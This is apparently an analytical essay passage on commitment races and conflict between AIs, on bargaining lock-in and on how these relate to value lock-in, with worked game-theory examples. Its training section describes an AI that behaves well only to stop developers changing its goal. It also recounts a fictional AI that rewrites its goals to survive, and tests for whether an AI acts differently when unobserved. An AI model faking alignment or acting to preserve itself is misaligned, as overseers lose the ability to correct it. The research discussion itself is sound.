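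By the time this phase begins, the AIs have already made their most important choices. Before T, an AI can make commitments, change what it is able to learn about the other, or prepare by thinking more and developing new abilities. Its abilities can also change for reasons outside its control. For example, someone else might invent a better tool for inspecting an AI's internal computations, which would make commitments easier to verify.

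An AI can commit to part of its bargaining program and leave the rest open. For example, Alice, an AI bargaining with Bob, might rule out accepting less than half. She might also commit indirectly, such as by leaving her remaining choices to a successor. These partial commitments let her influence Bob early while she waits to learn more or to become capable of more sophisticated promises. But they can also fix her policy gradually, so she may rule out a possible compromise long before she decides what to demand.

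The most surprising option is to block news of the other side's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she is committed to it. Bob might commit to a demand incompatible with her program, hoping she will see it and give way. If she blocks news of his commitments until she can prove her own, his commitment can't influence her, and he has less reason to make it. This is risky because Bob might do the same, and then neither would know what the other had committed to.

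Speed is no longer the main factor in this model. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that an AI gives in to whatever commitments it knows about, as Kokotajlo's cowards do, or that it maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). An AI's program can also set out different responses to different rivals, so a rival's early commitment doesn't limit the AI to conceding or fighting. Haste can still cause disaster, but even two AIs that consider every contingency might choose programs that clash.

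### Why an AI might commit before looking

In a follow-up, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains how that could happen. Suppose Alice registers her program on a server that both AIs trust, and Bob can read it before he chooses his own. If he reads it, he can pick a demand compatible with hers and avoid a fight. But looking first is evidence that he will concede, because it means he is probably planning to adapt to her demands. Alice can anticipate this, so she has a reason to write a program that demands more from anyone who looked before committing.

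A simple example shows what Bob has to weigh. The resource is worth 1. If he looks first, he gets 0.4, because Alice's program takes 60% from anyone who looks. If he commits to 60% without looking, he gets 0.6 unless Alice has done the same, in which case they fight. Let *p* be the chance that she has, and let *c* be what a fight is worth to him. Committing blind is then worth 0.6(1 − *p*) + *cp* on average, which is more than 0.4 when

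*p* < 0.2 / (0.6 − *c*).

If a fight is worth 0 to Bob, because it destroys the resource and nothing else, he does better by committing blind as long as the chance of a clash is below 1/3. If a fight is worth −1, because he also loses something as valuable as the resource, the chance must be below 1/8. If it is worth −10, the chance must be below about 2%. A worse fight makes Bob more cautious, but it also gives him reason to expect the same of Alice, which makes a clash seem less likely.

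Alice faces the same choice. Suppose a fight is worth 0 and each AI thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the other will commit blind. Both then commit, so they are certain to fight. Each made the better choice given its belief, but both beliefs were badly wrong.

Game theorists usually avoid this result by predicting a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's actual strategy. If looking first always yields 0.4, this game has three equilibria. In two of them, one AI commits blind and the other looks, so they never fight. In the third, each commits blind with probability 1/3, so they fight one time in nine. If a fight is worth −1, they fight one time in 64 instead.

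DiGiovanni sees no good reason to assume that the AIs will reach an equilibrium. Bob would need accurate beliefs about Alice's strategy to reach one, and the surest way to get them is to look at it, which he has a reason not to do. Her past behaviour may not help much, because she may have changed her views about other agents since then, and her earlier disputes may have had much lower stakes. Without that assumption, the chance of a fight in this example could be anything from zero to one, depending on what the AIs believe about each other.

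Bob also has options between looking and committing fully. He could first commit never to accept less than 45% and then look. If Alice learns of this minimum before she commits, she has no reason to demand 60%. He would also avoid a fight with any rival that had already committed to 55% or less. But because he would choose the minimum before looking, he and Alice would fight if she had already committed to 60%. A lower minimum makes a fight less likely but protects less of his share.

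The argument is weaker if Alice can't tell whether Bob looked, or if AIs that look first often refuse to concede, in which case her extra demand would start fights instead of winning concessions. DiGiovanni claims that the ability to make flexible, credible promises doesn't guarantee agreement, because each AI may expect to do worse if it adapts to the other. The example supports this by showing that the incentive can exist, but its numbers don't measure how strong it would be in a real dispute. DiGiovanni doesn't claim that clashes are inevitable or that it is rational to risk them.

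### Slow verification and demands that yield

Two AIs can also clash when neither is trying to avoid information, as with the two successors that were each locked into demanding 60%. Either might have settled for 40% if it had learned in time that the other had already committed.

The danger depends on how long verification takes compared with the period in which the AIs are likely to commit. Suppose verification takes three days, and each AI commits at a random moment in the same 30-day period. If they commit at least three days apart, the later AI learns of the earlier commitment in time and settles for 40%. The chance that they commit less than three days apart is 1 − (1 − 3/30)², or 19%. If the fear of coming second makes both commit within the first seven days, the chance rises to 67%, even if both have thought carefully about what to demand.

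If verification took only an hour, those chances would fall to about 0.3% and 1.2%. Faster verification would therefore nearly eliminate this kind of accident, but it wouldn't help when an AI can look and chooses not to.

DiGiovanni considers having each AI demand 60% but withdraw the demand if it finds that the other has made an incompatible one, and replies that rivals might exploit this. In the earlier example, suppose Bob's program demands 60% but drops to 40% when there is a clash. If Alice's behaviour didn't depend on his program, this would be better for him than an unconditional demand, because he would still get 0.6 whenever she was going to concede and would get 0.4 instead of a fight whenever she wasn't. But if Alice can see that his program yields, she can demand 60% without risk. Bob would then get 0.4 every time, as if he had looked first. If a fight is worth 0, he would do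 better with an unconditional demand whenever he thought the chance of a clash was below 1/3.

This reply works only if Alice's program responds to Bob's. If she has already committed to 60% regardless of what he does, he loses nothing by yielding and prevents a war. Bob therefore has to guess whether he is more likely to meet a rival that would exploit his willingness to yield or one that has already committed. A safe Pareto improvement is meant to make a clash less damaging without rewarding higher demands, as yielding can.

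### What the model leaves out

DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither AI has private information, such as knowledge of its own military strength that it can't or won't share. It also assumes that only two AIs interact at a time, so their reputations with others don't affect what they do, and it leaves out the choices of human developers. DiGiovanni doesn't consider any of these simplifications trivial, but expects that adding private information and imperfect credibility wouldn't change which precautions look best. Even if that is right, adding them could change how often AIs fight.

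In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton treats private information as a separate cause of war. A country that believes another will probably give up without much of a fight may decide that attacking is worth the risk, and it will sometimes be wrong. AIs might avoid such wars if they could prove their strength and willingness to fight, for example by letting rivals inspect copies of them. They could still make incompatible commitments, because they will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. The model leaves out the other problems to isolate this one.

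Imperfect credibility could make matters better or worse. If Alice doubts that Bob will keep his word, he gains less from committing blind, and he may be able to back down after a clash. But Clifton warns that making commitments somewhat more credible could encourage AIs to carry out threats more often and increase the total losses from conflict. Losses may therefore not rise in proportion to credibility.

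Early AIs might also be able to start a destructive war before they can design successors, inspect one another or anticipate future disputes. They would then be little better than people at proving their intentions. Even if they could build a more transparent successor, a rival might gain a decisive advantage before they finished. The sophisticated promises in DiGiovanni's model might therefore not be possible in the first dangerous disputes, although crude commitments would be.

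Reputation is harder to assess. An AI that yields in public may face higher demands from everyone who saw it, which is a reason to be stubborn, but one that starts ruinous wars may find that nobody will deal with it. Kokotajlo argues that committing early can benefit an agent even when agents meet repeatedly and care about their reputations. The argument draws on the folk theorem, a game theory result that repeated play can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. Repeated dealings therefore might or might not discourage reckless commitments.

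The model's most important omission is probably the developers, who choose how to train Alice and Bob. In the model, the two AIs start with beliefs and preferences and then decide what to commit to, but training could settle much of their bargaining policy before either AI makes a decision.

### What training could leave behind

An AI that fails to reach agreements during training will usually earn less reward, so it learns to get along with the agents it trains with and others like them. Torges argues that this gives no assurance that it will get along with an AI from another lab. For example, one AI might have learned to favour the division with the largest total benefit, while the other favours the most equal one. Each would look cooperative in its own developer's tests, and the disagreement might first appear in an important dispute.

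Torges imagines two AIs that dispute some territory. One proposes a division, and if the other rejects it, they go to war. The second AI might reject an offer even though war is worse for both, because a habit of refusing unfair offers makes it harder to exploit. Developers could prevent such wars by building an AI that accepts every offer, but they probably wouldn't want to, because rivals would take advantage of it. The AIs might also fight a limited war and then negotiate again, but Torges says very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could make that impossible.

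Torges uses the ultimatum game as a human comparison. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In research by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, the average offer among Western university students was usually between 42% and 48%. Across fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% to 57%. A meta-analysis of such games found systematic cultural differences in how people respond to offers, but not in the offers they make. Most studies also find that people cooperate less in games with people from other cultures than with people from their own. Torges considers this only weak evidence, because people may simply distrust strangers. The comparison makes it plausible that upbringing can produce different standards of fairness, but AIs trained on much the same human writing might differ less than people from distant societies.

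Beliefs about other agents could become fixed in a similar way. If an AI trains mostly with agents that bluff, it may learn to treat threats as bluffs. Later experience may not correct this belief, because a rival's behaviour usually has several reasonable explanations. An AI that sees a rival back down once can't tell whether the rival always bluffs or had decided this dispute wasn't worth a war. In the model, beliefs like these would affect how likely Bob thinks it is that Alice has committed blind, and so whether he risks doing the same.

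Training could also change how bad a fight seems to the AI. Spite, unforgivingness and a taste for risk, which Clifton calls "conflict-prone preferences", make war more likely by shrinking the range of settlements that an AI prefers to fighting. In the earlier example, suppose a fight leaves both AIs with nothing, and Bob spitefully counts every unit that Alice gets as a loss of a quarter of a unit to himself. Accepting 40% is then worth 0.25 to him, and winning 60% is worth 0.5. He will commit blind if the chance of a clash is below 1/2, compared with 1/3 without the spite. If he counts each of her units as a loss of half a unit, the threshold rises to 3/4.

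A taste for risk has a similar effect. If Bob isn't spiteful but values each share at its square, 40% is worth 0.16 to him and 60% is worth 0.36, so he will accept up to about a 56% chance of a clash to get 60% instead of 40%. An unforgiving AI would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such AIs that prefer different settlements will act as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither decided to commit. Clifton thinks preferences this extreme are unlikely, but milder versions could still make the other causes of conflict worse.

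In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe several ways training could produce spite. One is competition for the highest score in a shared environment. Spite can also help an AI indirectly, because rivals concede more to an AI that seems willing to suffer losses in a fight. An AI that learns from people might copy their habit of retaliating when it does them no good. Finally, a tendency that is useful in training might become excessive elsewhere, just as human vengeance sometimes goes far beyond what would deter a repeat offence.

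Testing in the training environment might not reveal a harmful bargaining policy. Suppose several AIs learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. Since none of them betrays another, they never carry out the punishment, and training never penalises its severity. Developers would see peaceful AIs, and the disposition to punish without limit would appear only when one of them met an outsider it considered a traitor.

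Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect these to last longer than other parts of an AI's behaviour. An agent generally tries to preserve what it cares about but changes its tactics when they stop working. A mistaken belief about bluffing might therefore be easier to correct than spite, at least if the AI gets the evidence before it has to fight.

How early an AI's preferences become fixed depends on how training works. In one scenario, the AI first picks up a loose collection of motives that help it earn reward, such as harming rivals in certain situations, and these later "crystallize" into a more coherent goal. Once the AI understands that it is in training, it may behave well only to keep developers from changing that goal. Accidents early in training could then have lasting effects. In another scenario, such accidents do not have lasting effects because the result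 depends only on the training objective and the kinds of solution that neural networks tend to find. Spite could still emerge if the training objective rewards it, but developers would have more time to change that objective.

Macé and colleagues don't know which scenario is closer to the truth, or whether developers could predict an AI's eventual goals from its early motives. This is the main weakness in the argument about training. It identifies plausible pressures towards conflict, but doesn't show how strong they would be when training a powerful AI, or whether they would persist through later training with a different aim.

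### Rules that block later remedies

Developers could also fix part of a bargaining policy through a rule that seems unrelated to bargaining. For example, a ban on changing values without human approval could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal after a war. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. But developers who haven't thought about surrogate goals wouldn't know to include the exception.

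An AI that fixes its demands too early could make a surrogate goal useless, even if its developers left it free to adopt one. Suppose an AI sets its demands first, knowing that its successor will have a surrogate goal that attracts any threats. The original AI doesn't care about the surrogate goal, so it has little to lose from those threats and may choose higher demands. Rivals who foresee this have less reason to cooperate by aiming their threats at the new goal. If the AI adopts the surrogate goal first, it cares about those threats and has a reason to keep its demands moderate. DiGiovanni says only that surrogate goals arguably have to come before other bargaining commitments.

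## Where the two mechanisms coincide and where they differ

A ruler who wants to preserve a constitution and an AI that wants a larger share of a resource have different aims, but they would use much of the same technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "commitment technology" among the ways to lock in values, along with surveillance and permanently loyal AI. A country could use commitment technology to fix a bargaining policy by promising irrevocably to retaliate if anyone attacks it with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt the country too. DiGiovanni also connects the two kinds of lock-in, by counting a change in an agent's values as a commitment. Neither work compares them in detail.

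### Shared technology

Both kinds of lock-in can begin with the design of a successor. A ruler might train an AI that shares the regime's values, and a bargainer might train one that will demand 60% of whatever is being divided. The ruler wants the successor to judge every case as the ruler would, but the bargainer may prefer a successor that differs from its maker, such as one with a surrogate goal.

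A single document could set both an AI's values and its bargaining policy. Some developers write a model specification, which describes how their AI should behave and what it should value. DiGiovanni suggests that it could also contain strong norms of impartiality in bargaining, which outsiders could audit. If two AIs bargain over the specification of a successor that they train together, one negotiation could settle both the successor's values and how it approaches later negotiations.

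An AI could also change its own goals, though it normally has a reason to keep them. An AI that wants paperclips would judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, and reject it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explain that this reasoning fails only if the AI cares how other agents treat it and those agents can see at least some of its goals.

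In the story, programmers become afraid of an AI that cares only about paperclips. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of surviving with its old goal and a 90% chance with the new ones, and that it would spend half its resources on paperclips after the change. The change is then worthwhile even by its old goal, because it can expect to make 45% of the paperclips it could have made without interference, compared with 10% if it doesn't change.

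Later, the AI makes itself extremely averse to giving in to blackmail and makes sure that potential blackmailers know. By the time it is powerful enough to ignore everyone, it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips, and it searches itself for any hidden mechanism that might restore its old goal. This fictional story illustrates how a tactical concession could become a value that the AI protects.

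These methods are of limited use without verification. A ruler needs to know that an AI is loyal, and a bargainer needs to convince a rival that a commitment is real. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest putting an AI through simulated crises and using tools that read its internal computations. With good enough tools, testers could alter its beliefs to see what it would do if it were sure nobody was testing it. Finnveden et al. guess that having a human-level AI analyse every part of its own network would cost between 0.01 and 100 times as much as training it.

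A ruler who owns an AI can check it more easily than a rival can. The ruler can run as many copies and tests as the budget allows, while a rival gets only the access the other side grants and has to worry that the AI it inspected isn't the one the other side will use. Still, better tools would help both. A tool that let a rival verify that a promise is binding could probably also let a dictator verify that an automated army is loyal.

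Both kinds of lock-in can also rely on an AI that keeps enforcing terms after its builder has changed its mind. An AI that guards a constitution enforces it against later governments, and an AI that retaliates automatically does so even when its government would rather limit the damage.

### AI-enforced treaties

A treaty enforced by AI would lock in an institution and a bargaining policy at the same time. MacAskill suggests that two countries could enforce a treaty much as one country could enforce its constitution, provided each can verify that the other's military and police robots will obey the treaty. Verification is the hard part because it depends on future progress in understanding what an AI's neural network is doing.

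MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest another design, "treaty bots", which are third-party systems that enforce an agreement between two sides. *Treaty-Following AI* also proposes AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. These agents wouldn't necessarily punish violations by others, but a government that relied on them would find it hard to violate the treaty itself.

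Such treaties could solve what scholars of war call a commitment problem. Suppose country A has a 70% chance of winning a war against country B today but will have only a 30% chance in ten years, and a war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake. If they fight now, A can expect 63% of the total and B can expect 27%. Both would do better if A kept 65% permanently. But in ten years B could expect 63% from a war, so it will demand at least that much and leave A with at most 37%. Unless A cares a lot about the intervening years, it does better to attack now.

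If both armies will obey the treaty whatever their governments later want, B's promise is credible and A has no reason to attack. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue more generally that actors with different values could design an AI that embodies a compromise between them, then give it enough military power to enforce that compromise. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that an AI in control of weapons could guarantee to follow a set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can do. This would work only if the AIs could construct the deal and people trusted them.

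The treaty between A and B is an institutional lock-in because their shares no longer depend on which country is stronger. It is also a bargaining lock-in because B's response to failed negotiations is already settled. If B wants more in ten years, its own army will refuse to fight for it. A would keep 65% forever because it was more likely to win a war at the time the countries signed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such an agreement could persist even if both sides came to regret it. Countries could avoid this by giving the treaty an expiry date, but the commitment problem would return as that date approached. MacAskill expects that some AI-enforced treaties would benefit both sides, though not necessarily ones that last indefinitely.

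An early bargaining lock-in could also leave a country unable to sign a treaty that both sides later want. For this to happen, the country would have to have bound itself not to make deals, using the same technology that could have enforced one. *Freeing Thucydides* notes that banning particular AIs from bargaining wouldn't prevent a deal, since leaders could negotiate directly or use other AIs.

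### Is bargaining lock-in a kind of value lock-in?

Whether the two mechanisms coincide depends on what has become fixed. Macé and colleagues define an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. The definition excludes an agent that punishes cheats only to deter cheating. Spite is therefore a value, and so is a norm of fairness that an AI upholds for its own sake. If either becomes permanent, a value has been locked in, and much of its harm will come through bargaining.

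An AI can make a tactical commitment without locking in its values. If it demands 60% because it expects its rival to concede, it needn't care about fairness or about defeating anyone. It has fixed only what it will do in a particular dispute and may remain willing to revise all its values.

The boundary isn't sharp, because a tactic can turn into a value. Human vengefulness probably developed because it deterred attackers, but Macé and colleagues cite a review suggesting that people don't consciously consider deterrence when they decide how to take revenge, and may take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. An AI might make the same transition on purpose. Miller and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who suggested in 2008 that an AI could add a desire for revenge to its goals, even when taking it would leave the AI worse off, and then reveal this desire to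 an opponent. The AI would have a tactical reason for the change, but afterwards it would really want revenge. One way to classify such cases is to ask whether the agent, if free to drop the policy, would do so once it stopped being useful.

Even permanent spite isn't enough for global value lock-in, which requires all powerful actors to hold values from a narrow set. One spiteful AI among rivals with many different values doesn't meet that condition unless it defeats them or they become like it. Miller and colleagues describe how rivals might become alike when many AIs compete so fiercely that doing slightly worse than the others is fatal. Each AI can then gain by giving up a little of its original goal for goals that influence other AIs more effectively. Under some conditions, the survivors would have almost identical goals. If that lasted, bargaining pressure would have caused global value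 lock-in without any ruler imposing it.

Preserving values may require a fixed bargaining policy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine a civilisation whose distant colonies keep the same values but develop different ways of pursuing them. Each colony could carry the same set of rules, chosen in advance, for settling disagreements when colonies meet.

Some people who discuss lock-in research treat conflict between AIs as a separate risk. They accept that dividing power among several superintelligent AIs could be catastrophic, for example if the AIs tortured simulations of each other's principals to gain leverage. But they see lock-in research as the study of concentrated or stable states, which share features that precautions can target. Separating the two risks is reasonable for tactical commitments, since a war could do all its damage without leaving anything stable behind. It is less convincing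 for spite or a rigid norm of fairness, which could persist through many disputes.

### Intended and unintended lock-in

Value lock-in usually happens because someone wants it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten, who tried to end the worship of every god except Aten, the sun disc. He gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to the old religion and tore many of the monuments down. He might have prevented this if he had been able to enforce his wishes permanently.

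People with better values may want lock-in too. MacAskill points out that failing to lock in one's values can seem morally reckless, because a fascist regime might take over later. Values may also settle without anyone having chosen them, as in gradual disempowerment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the world's values might stabilise by default if people stopped dying, technology stopped advancing, and anyone could cheaply build equally capable AI with any goal.

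Bargaining lock-in can be a mistake from everyone's point of view. Clifton defines costly conflict as an outcome that all the agents like less than some other achievable outcome. A ruinous war between two AIs that are each committed to getting 60% fits this definition, because both would have preferred a 60–40 split in either direction. Each AI wanted to commit to 60%, but not if the other did too.

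Two AIs whose values do not favour conflict both have a reason to look for a way to avoid a clash before they commit to bargaining policies. A dictator who wants to lock in a regime has no similar reason to cooperate with people who are trying to prevent it. This contrast is weaker if the AIs' values favour conflict. A spiteful AI may be satisfied with a war that ruins its rival, even if the war is disastrous for people.

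### One dominant power or several

Values are easiest to lock in when one power dominates. Rivals have often disrupted regimes that wanted to stay the same, and a dominant institution would have no such rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but began to rearm after a US fleet arrived in 1853.

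Bargaining lock-in requires at least two powers, since an agent that can take what it wants has little reason to make threats or promises. Miller and colleagues similarly argue that an AI far more powerful than everyone else has no bargaining reason to change its goals, because it doesn't have to worry about how others treat it, but that an AI facing a few powerful rivals will probably make some changes.

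The conditions that best protect values from outside pressure therefore also remove the main motive for bargaining commitments. The two arguments are largely about different futures. Concentrating power might prevent a war between AIs but make it easier for whoever holds it to lock in bad values. Dividing power would make value lock-in harder but create more disputes in which commitments could clash.

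A dominant institution would also have to prevent conflict within itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that if each part interprets the institution's goals separately, the parts could develop slightly different values and fight one another. This is partly why they think the institution might have a central authority to interpret the goals for everyone.

Under defence-dominance, where conquest is almost impossible, many countries could lock in different values at the same time without any of them ruling the rest. MacAskill notes that a country could use AGI to fix its values within its own borders. Those values could last indefinitely if the country came to dominate the world or could reliably keep its share of power.

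Such a world would still be vulnerable to threats, because a threat needn't involve an invasion. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Bob cares a lot about the treatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can therefore extort resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat large numbers of animals, and she could carry out the threat on her own territory. If she has committed to carrying out her threats and he has committed never to give in, the animals suffer and neither side gains anything.

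On moral views that give bad things much more weight than good ones, executed threats could cancel out most of the value of the future while using only a small fraction of its resources. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with the best values might lose most of their resources to extortion, because they may be less willing to threaten others. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't examined threats in depth. They aren't sure that the different groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would be stable. A defence-dominant world could therefore have both fixed values and fixed bargaining policies for a very long time.

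### How one could lead to the other

A failure to agree could decide whose values are later fixed. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs negotiate over a successor's values, and one threatens to use a doomsday device. They could agree beforehand on a less destructive fallback, under which both would attempt a takeover if the talks failed but neither would use the device. If one of them won, it could presumably choose the successor's values alone, so the values that last may be those of whichever AI was better at fighting.

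Less dramatic failures caused by spite or delay could also affect whose values prevail. Macé and colleagues suggest that spite could prevent well-intentioned AIs from forming alliances to deter AIs with bad aims. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) argues that deals made while neither side knows how things will turn out tend to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power. If countries instead wait until one is clearly ahead, they may get institutions that mostly reflect the leader's bargaining power.

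Values that are already fixed can in turn make agreement harder. Suppose two groups are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources they are competing for. If both have linear values, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much, each considers war as good as a guaranteed 40% of the resources, so they can agree on any split between 40–60 and 60–40. If value instead increases with the square root of resources, war is only as good as a guaranteed 20%, and they can agree on any split between 20–80 and 80–20, a range three times as wide.

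*Convergence and Compromise* likewise finds less room for compromise between linear values. A group that wants a conventional utopia might be content with the Milky Way and leave every other accessible galaxy to a group that wants to maximise total wellbeing, so both would get almost everything they wanted. Two groups that want to fill all the galaxies with different things have much less to offer each other. Similar values can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. For example, two people who care about worship but serve different gods may gain less from compromising with each other than either would from compromising with an environmentalist.

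*Freeing Thucydides* argues that conflicting goals are mostly not an obstacle to a deal. The example of the two groups supports this, since even those with linear values have a range of splits that both prefer to war. But no split will work if, for example, one group's fixed values include a sacred duty to control at least two-thirds of the resources and the other group won't accept less than 40%. A group that can't change its values also can't win trust by adopting some of its rivals' aims, as the AI in Miller and colleagues' story did. On the other hand, fixed values could make a group more predictable, and a rival that has verified them has less reason to suspect a bluff.

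If one power comes to dominate, bargaining between powers on Earth ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways this could happen. One country or coalition might become much stronger than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to a world government to manage rapid technological change. If they negotiate one, its constitution could last an extremely long time, and the parties' bargaining policies would help determine its terms. A rash commitment by one country could then affect the world long after that country had lost the power to threaten others.

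A dominant power could also end beneficial bargaining. *Convergence and Compromise* lists concentration of power as an obstacle to trade between people with different moral views, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the correct view. The end of bargaining might not be permanent, however. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an alien civilisation could be at least as powerful as a dominant institution from Earth when they first meet. The institution would then need a bargaining policy, which it might have fixed a billion years earlier.

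## Whether more capable successors would correct an early mistake

Both arguments concern mistakes that people or AI systems make early, when they know less than their successors will. One objection to both is that the successors would correct these mistakes. A civilisation that studied ethics for a thousand years might abandon a bad constitution, and an AI that understood bargaining far better than any human might find a way to prevent a war that nobody wanted.

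### Whether reflection brings values together

For values, the objection is strongest if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks. Careful reasoners who start with very different values might then reach the same conclusions, much as people from different cultures agree about arithmetic. Many moral disagreements also turn out to be about facts. For example, two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may differ only over what legalisation would lead to.

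In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that superintelligent advisers could resolve many such disputes. Each person could run billions of simulations of what they would believe after millions of years of thought. A surprising number of people who read drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and doing it.

Values might also converge without moral realism. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention one way this could happen, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, it may contain many distant agents that reason alike but want different things. Each might treat its decision to help the others as evidence that they will help in return. They could then all pursue roughly the same compromise between their values.

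Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that it may be that almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. They also concede that if either route leads to convergence, their argument applies only to institutions that refuse to reflect, and they hope few would refuse.

Such a refusal doesn't require an outright ban on philosophy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having less-informed copies of an AI check the conclusions of better-informed ones. If an accurate summary of those conclusions would convince the less-informed copy that the other had broken a rule the less-informed copy never wanted broken, the institution treats this as a sign of drift. If a slave-owning society had used this test, an AI that came to see slavery as wrong would have failed it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their methods suppress changes from learning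 and reflection along with unwanted ones. Supervisors in such an institution become more likely to overrule a successor as it learns more about ethics.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would follow the results of open-ended reflection even if nobody stopped them. Politicians choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice. If you learned that, after countless years of thought, you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. An adviser could try to explain the argument to you, but Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

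Wealth might make people more willing to act on moral conclusions. Once they have everything they want for themselves, even a weak wish to do good could determine how they spend the rest. So far the evidence is poor. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against moral convergence applies whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct view may be so strange that people who learn it won't want to act on it. If it is false, there is little reason for everyone's reflection to end in the same place. Even two people who become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, might disagree about which experiences are best. Present agreement is weak evidence of convergence because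 people have done so little moral reflection. Similarly, people who start from the same spot and walk in different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but may not be after a hundred miles.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold, but correcting an early mistake takes less agreement. The two utilitarians would build different utopias, but both would abolish a regime that tortured its subjects. The point about motivation weakens the objection more, because it applies even to an obvious wrong if the people in power benefit from it.

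People with better values could also correct some mistakes without persuading anyone. If most people never come to care about digital minds, a minority who do could pay the rest to treat those minds well. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, assuming humanity survives, from under 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%. But this kind of trade works only if the minority has something to offer and others don't use threats to take it. A failure of bargaining could therefore remove one way to correct bad values.

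### The case that capable agents would avoid fighting

In bargaining, the objection is that fighting is wasteful, so very intelligent agents should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. DiGiovanni criticises several such arguments in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), but still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict.

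The defenders of this view have a specific policy in mind, which Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* takes from a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Suppose two players in an ultimatum game have $10 to divide, and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. Under this policy, she accepts an offer of $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer would keep $6 if she accepted, so on average he gets just under $5 and gains nothing by offering less than $5. She accepts an offer of $1, which would leave him $9, with a probability just under 5/9. Rejecting every offer below $5 would also give the proposer a reason to be fair, but both would get nothing whenever he wasn't.

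The same method works in Chicken. In Samin's example, a fair outcome is worth 2 to each driver. A driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves and loses 100 if they crash. The other driver should swerve 97% of the time, so that refusing to swerve is worth 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the 2 from a fair outcome. Never swerving would also deter a rational opponent, but it would guarantee a crash with anyone who had committed to not swerving anyway.

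For example, Alice and Bob are bargaining over a resource worth 1. Bob demands 60%, and Alice thinks half is fair. If a fight is worth 0 to Bob, Alice can concede just under five times in six and still make his demand unprofitable. If a fight is worth −1 to him, she can concede almost 94% of the time, and if it is worth −10, about 99%. Alice needs to fight less often when Bob has more to lose from a fight.

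Samin argues that the timing of Bob's commitment doesn't matter, because Alice can respond to his demand the same way whether he made it just now or committed to it years ago. If so, an early mistake by one side would usually do little harm. Samin expects even this harm to be rare, because potential threateners would see that threats wouldn't benefit them.

The policy draws on logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the result of its reasoning wherever others run or predict that reasoning. Alice therefore considers how her policy affects what others choose to demand, even when Bob has already made his demand. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) presents the case of the two AIs that each demand 60%. One commenter replied that smart agents who follow this theory would solve the problem easily, and linked to Samin's post.

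### What a rival believed beforehand

DiGiovanni answered that Bob has no reason to threaten Alice if he knows her policy, but he may have committed to the threat when he expected her to follow a different policy. A choice can be the best one available before the facts are known (*ex ante*) and still turn out worse than the alternatives (*ex post*), so the wastefulness of war shows only that somebody will regret it.

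Suppose four-fifths of the AIs that Bob might meet always concede to a demand for 60%, and the rest follow Samin's policy. He can't tell them apart in advance, a fight is worth 0 to him, and everyone would accept an even split. Committing to 60% gives him about 0.58 on average, compared with 0.5 from an even split, so he commits. To make this unprofitable, the AIs that follow the policy would have to fight him more than five times in six.

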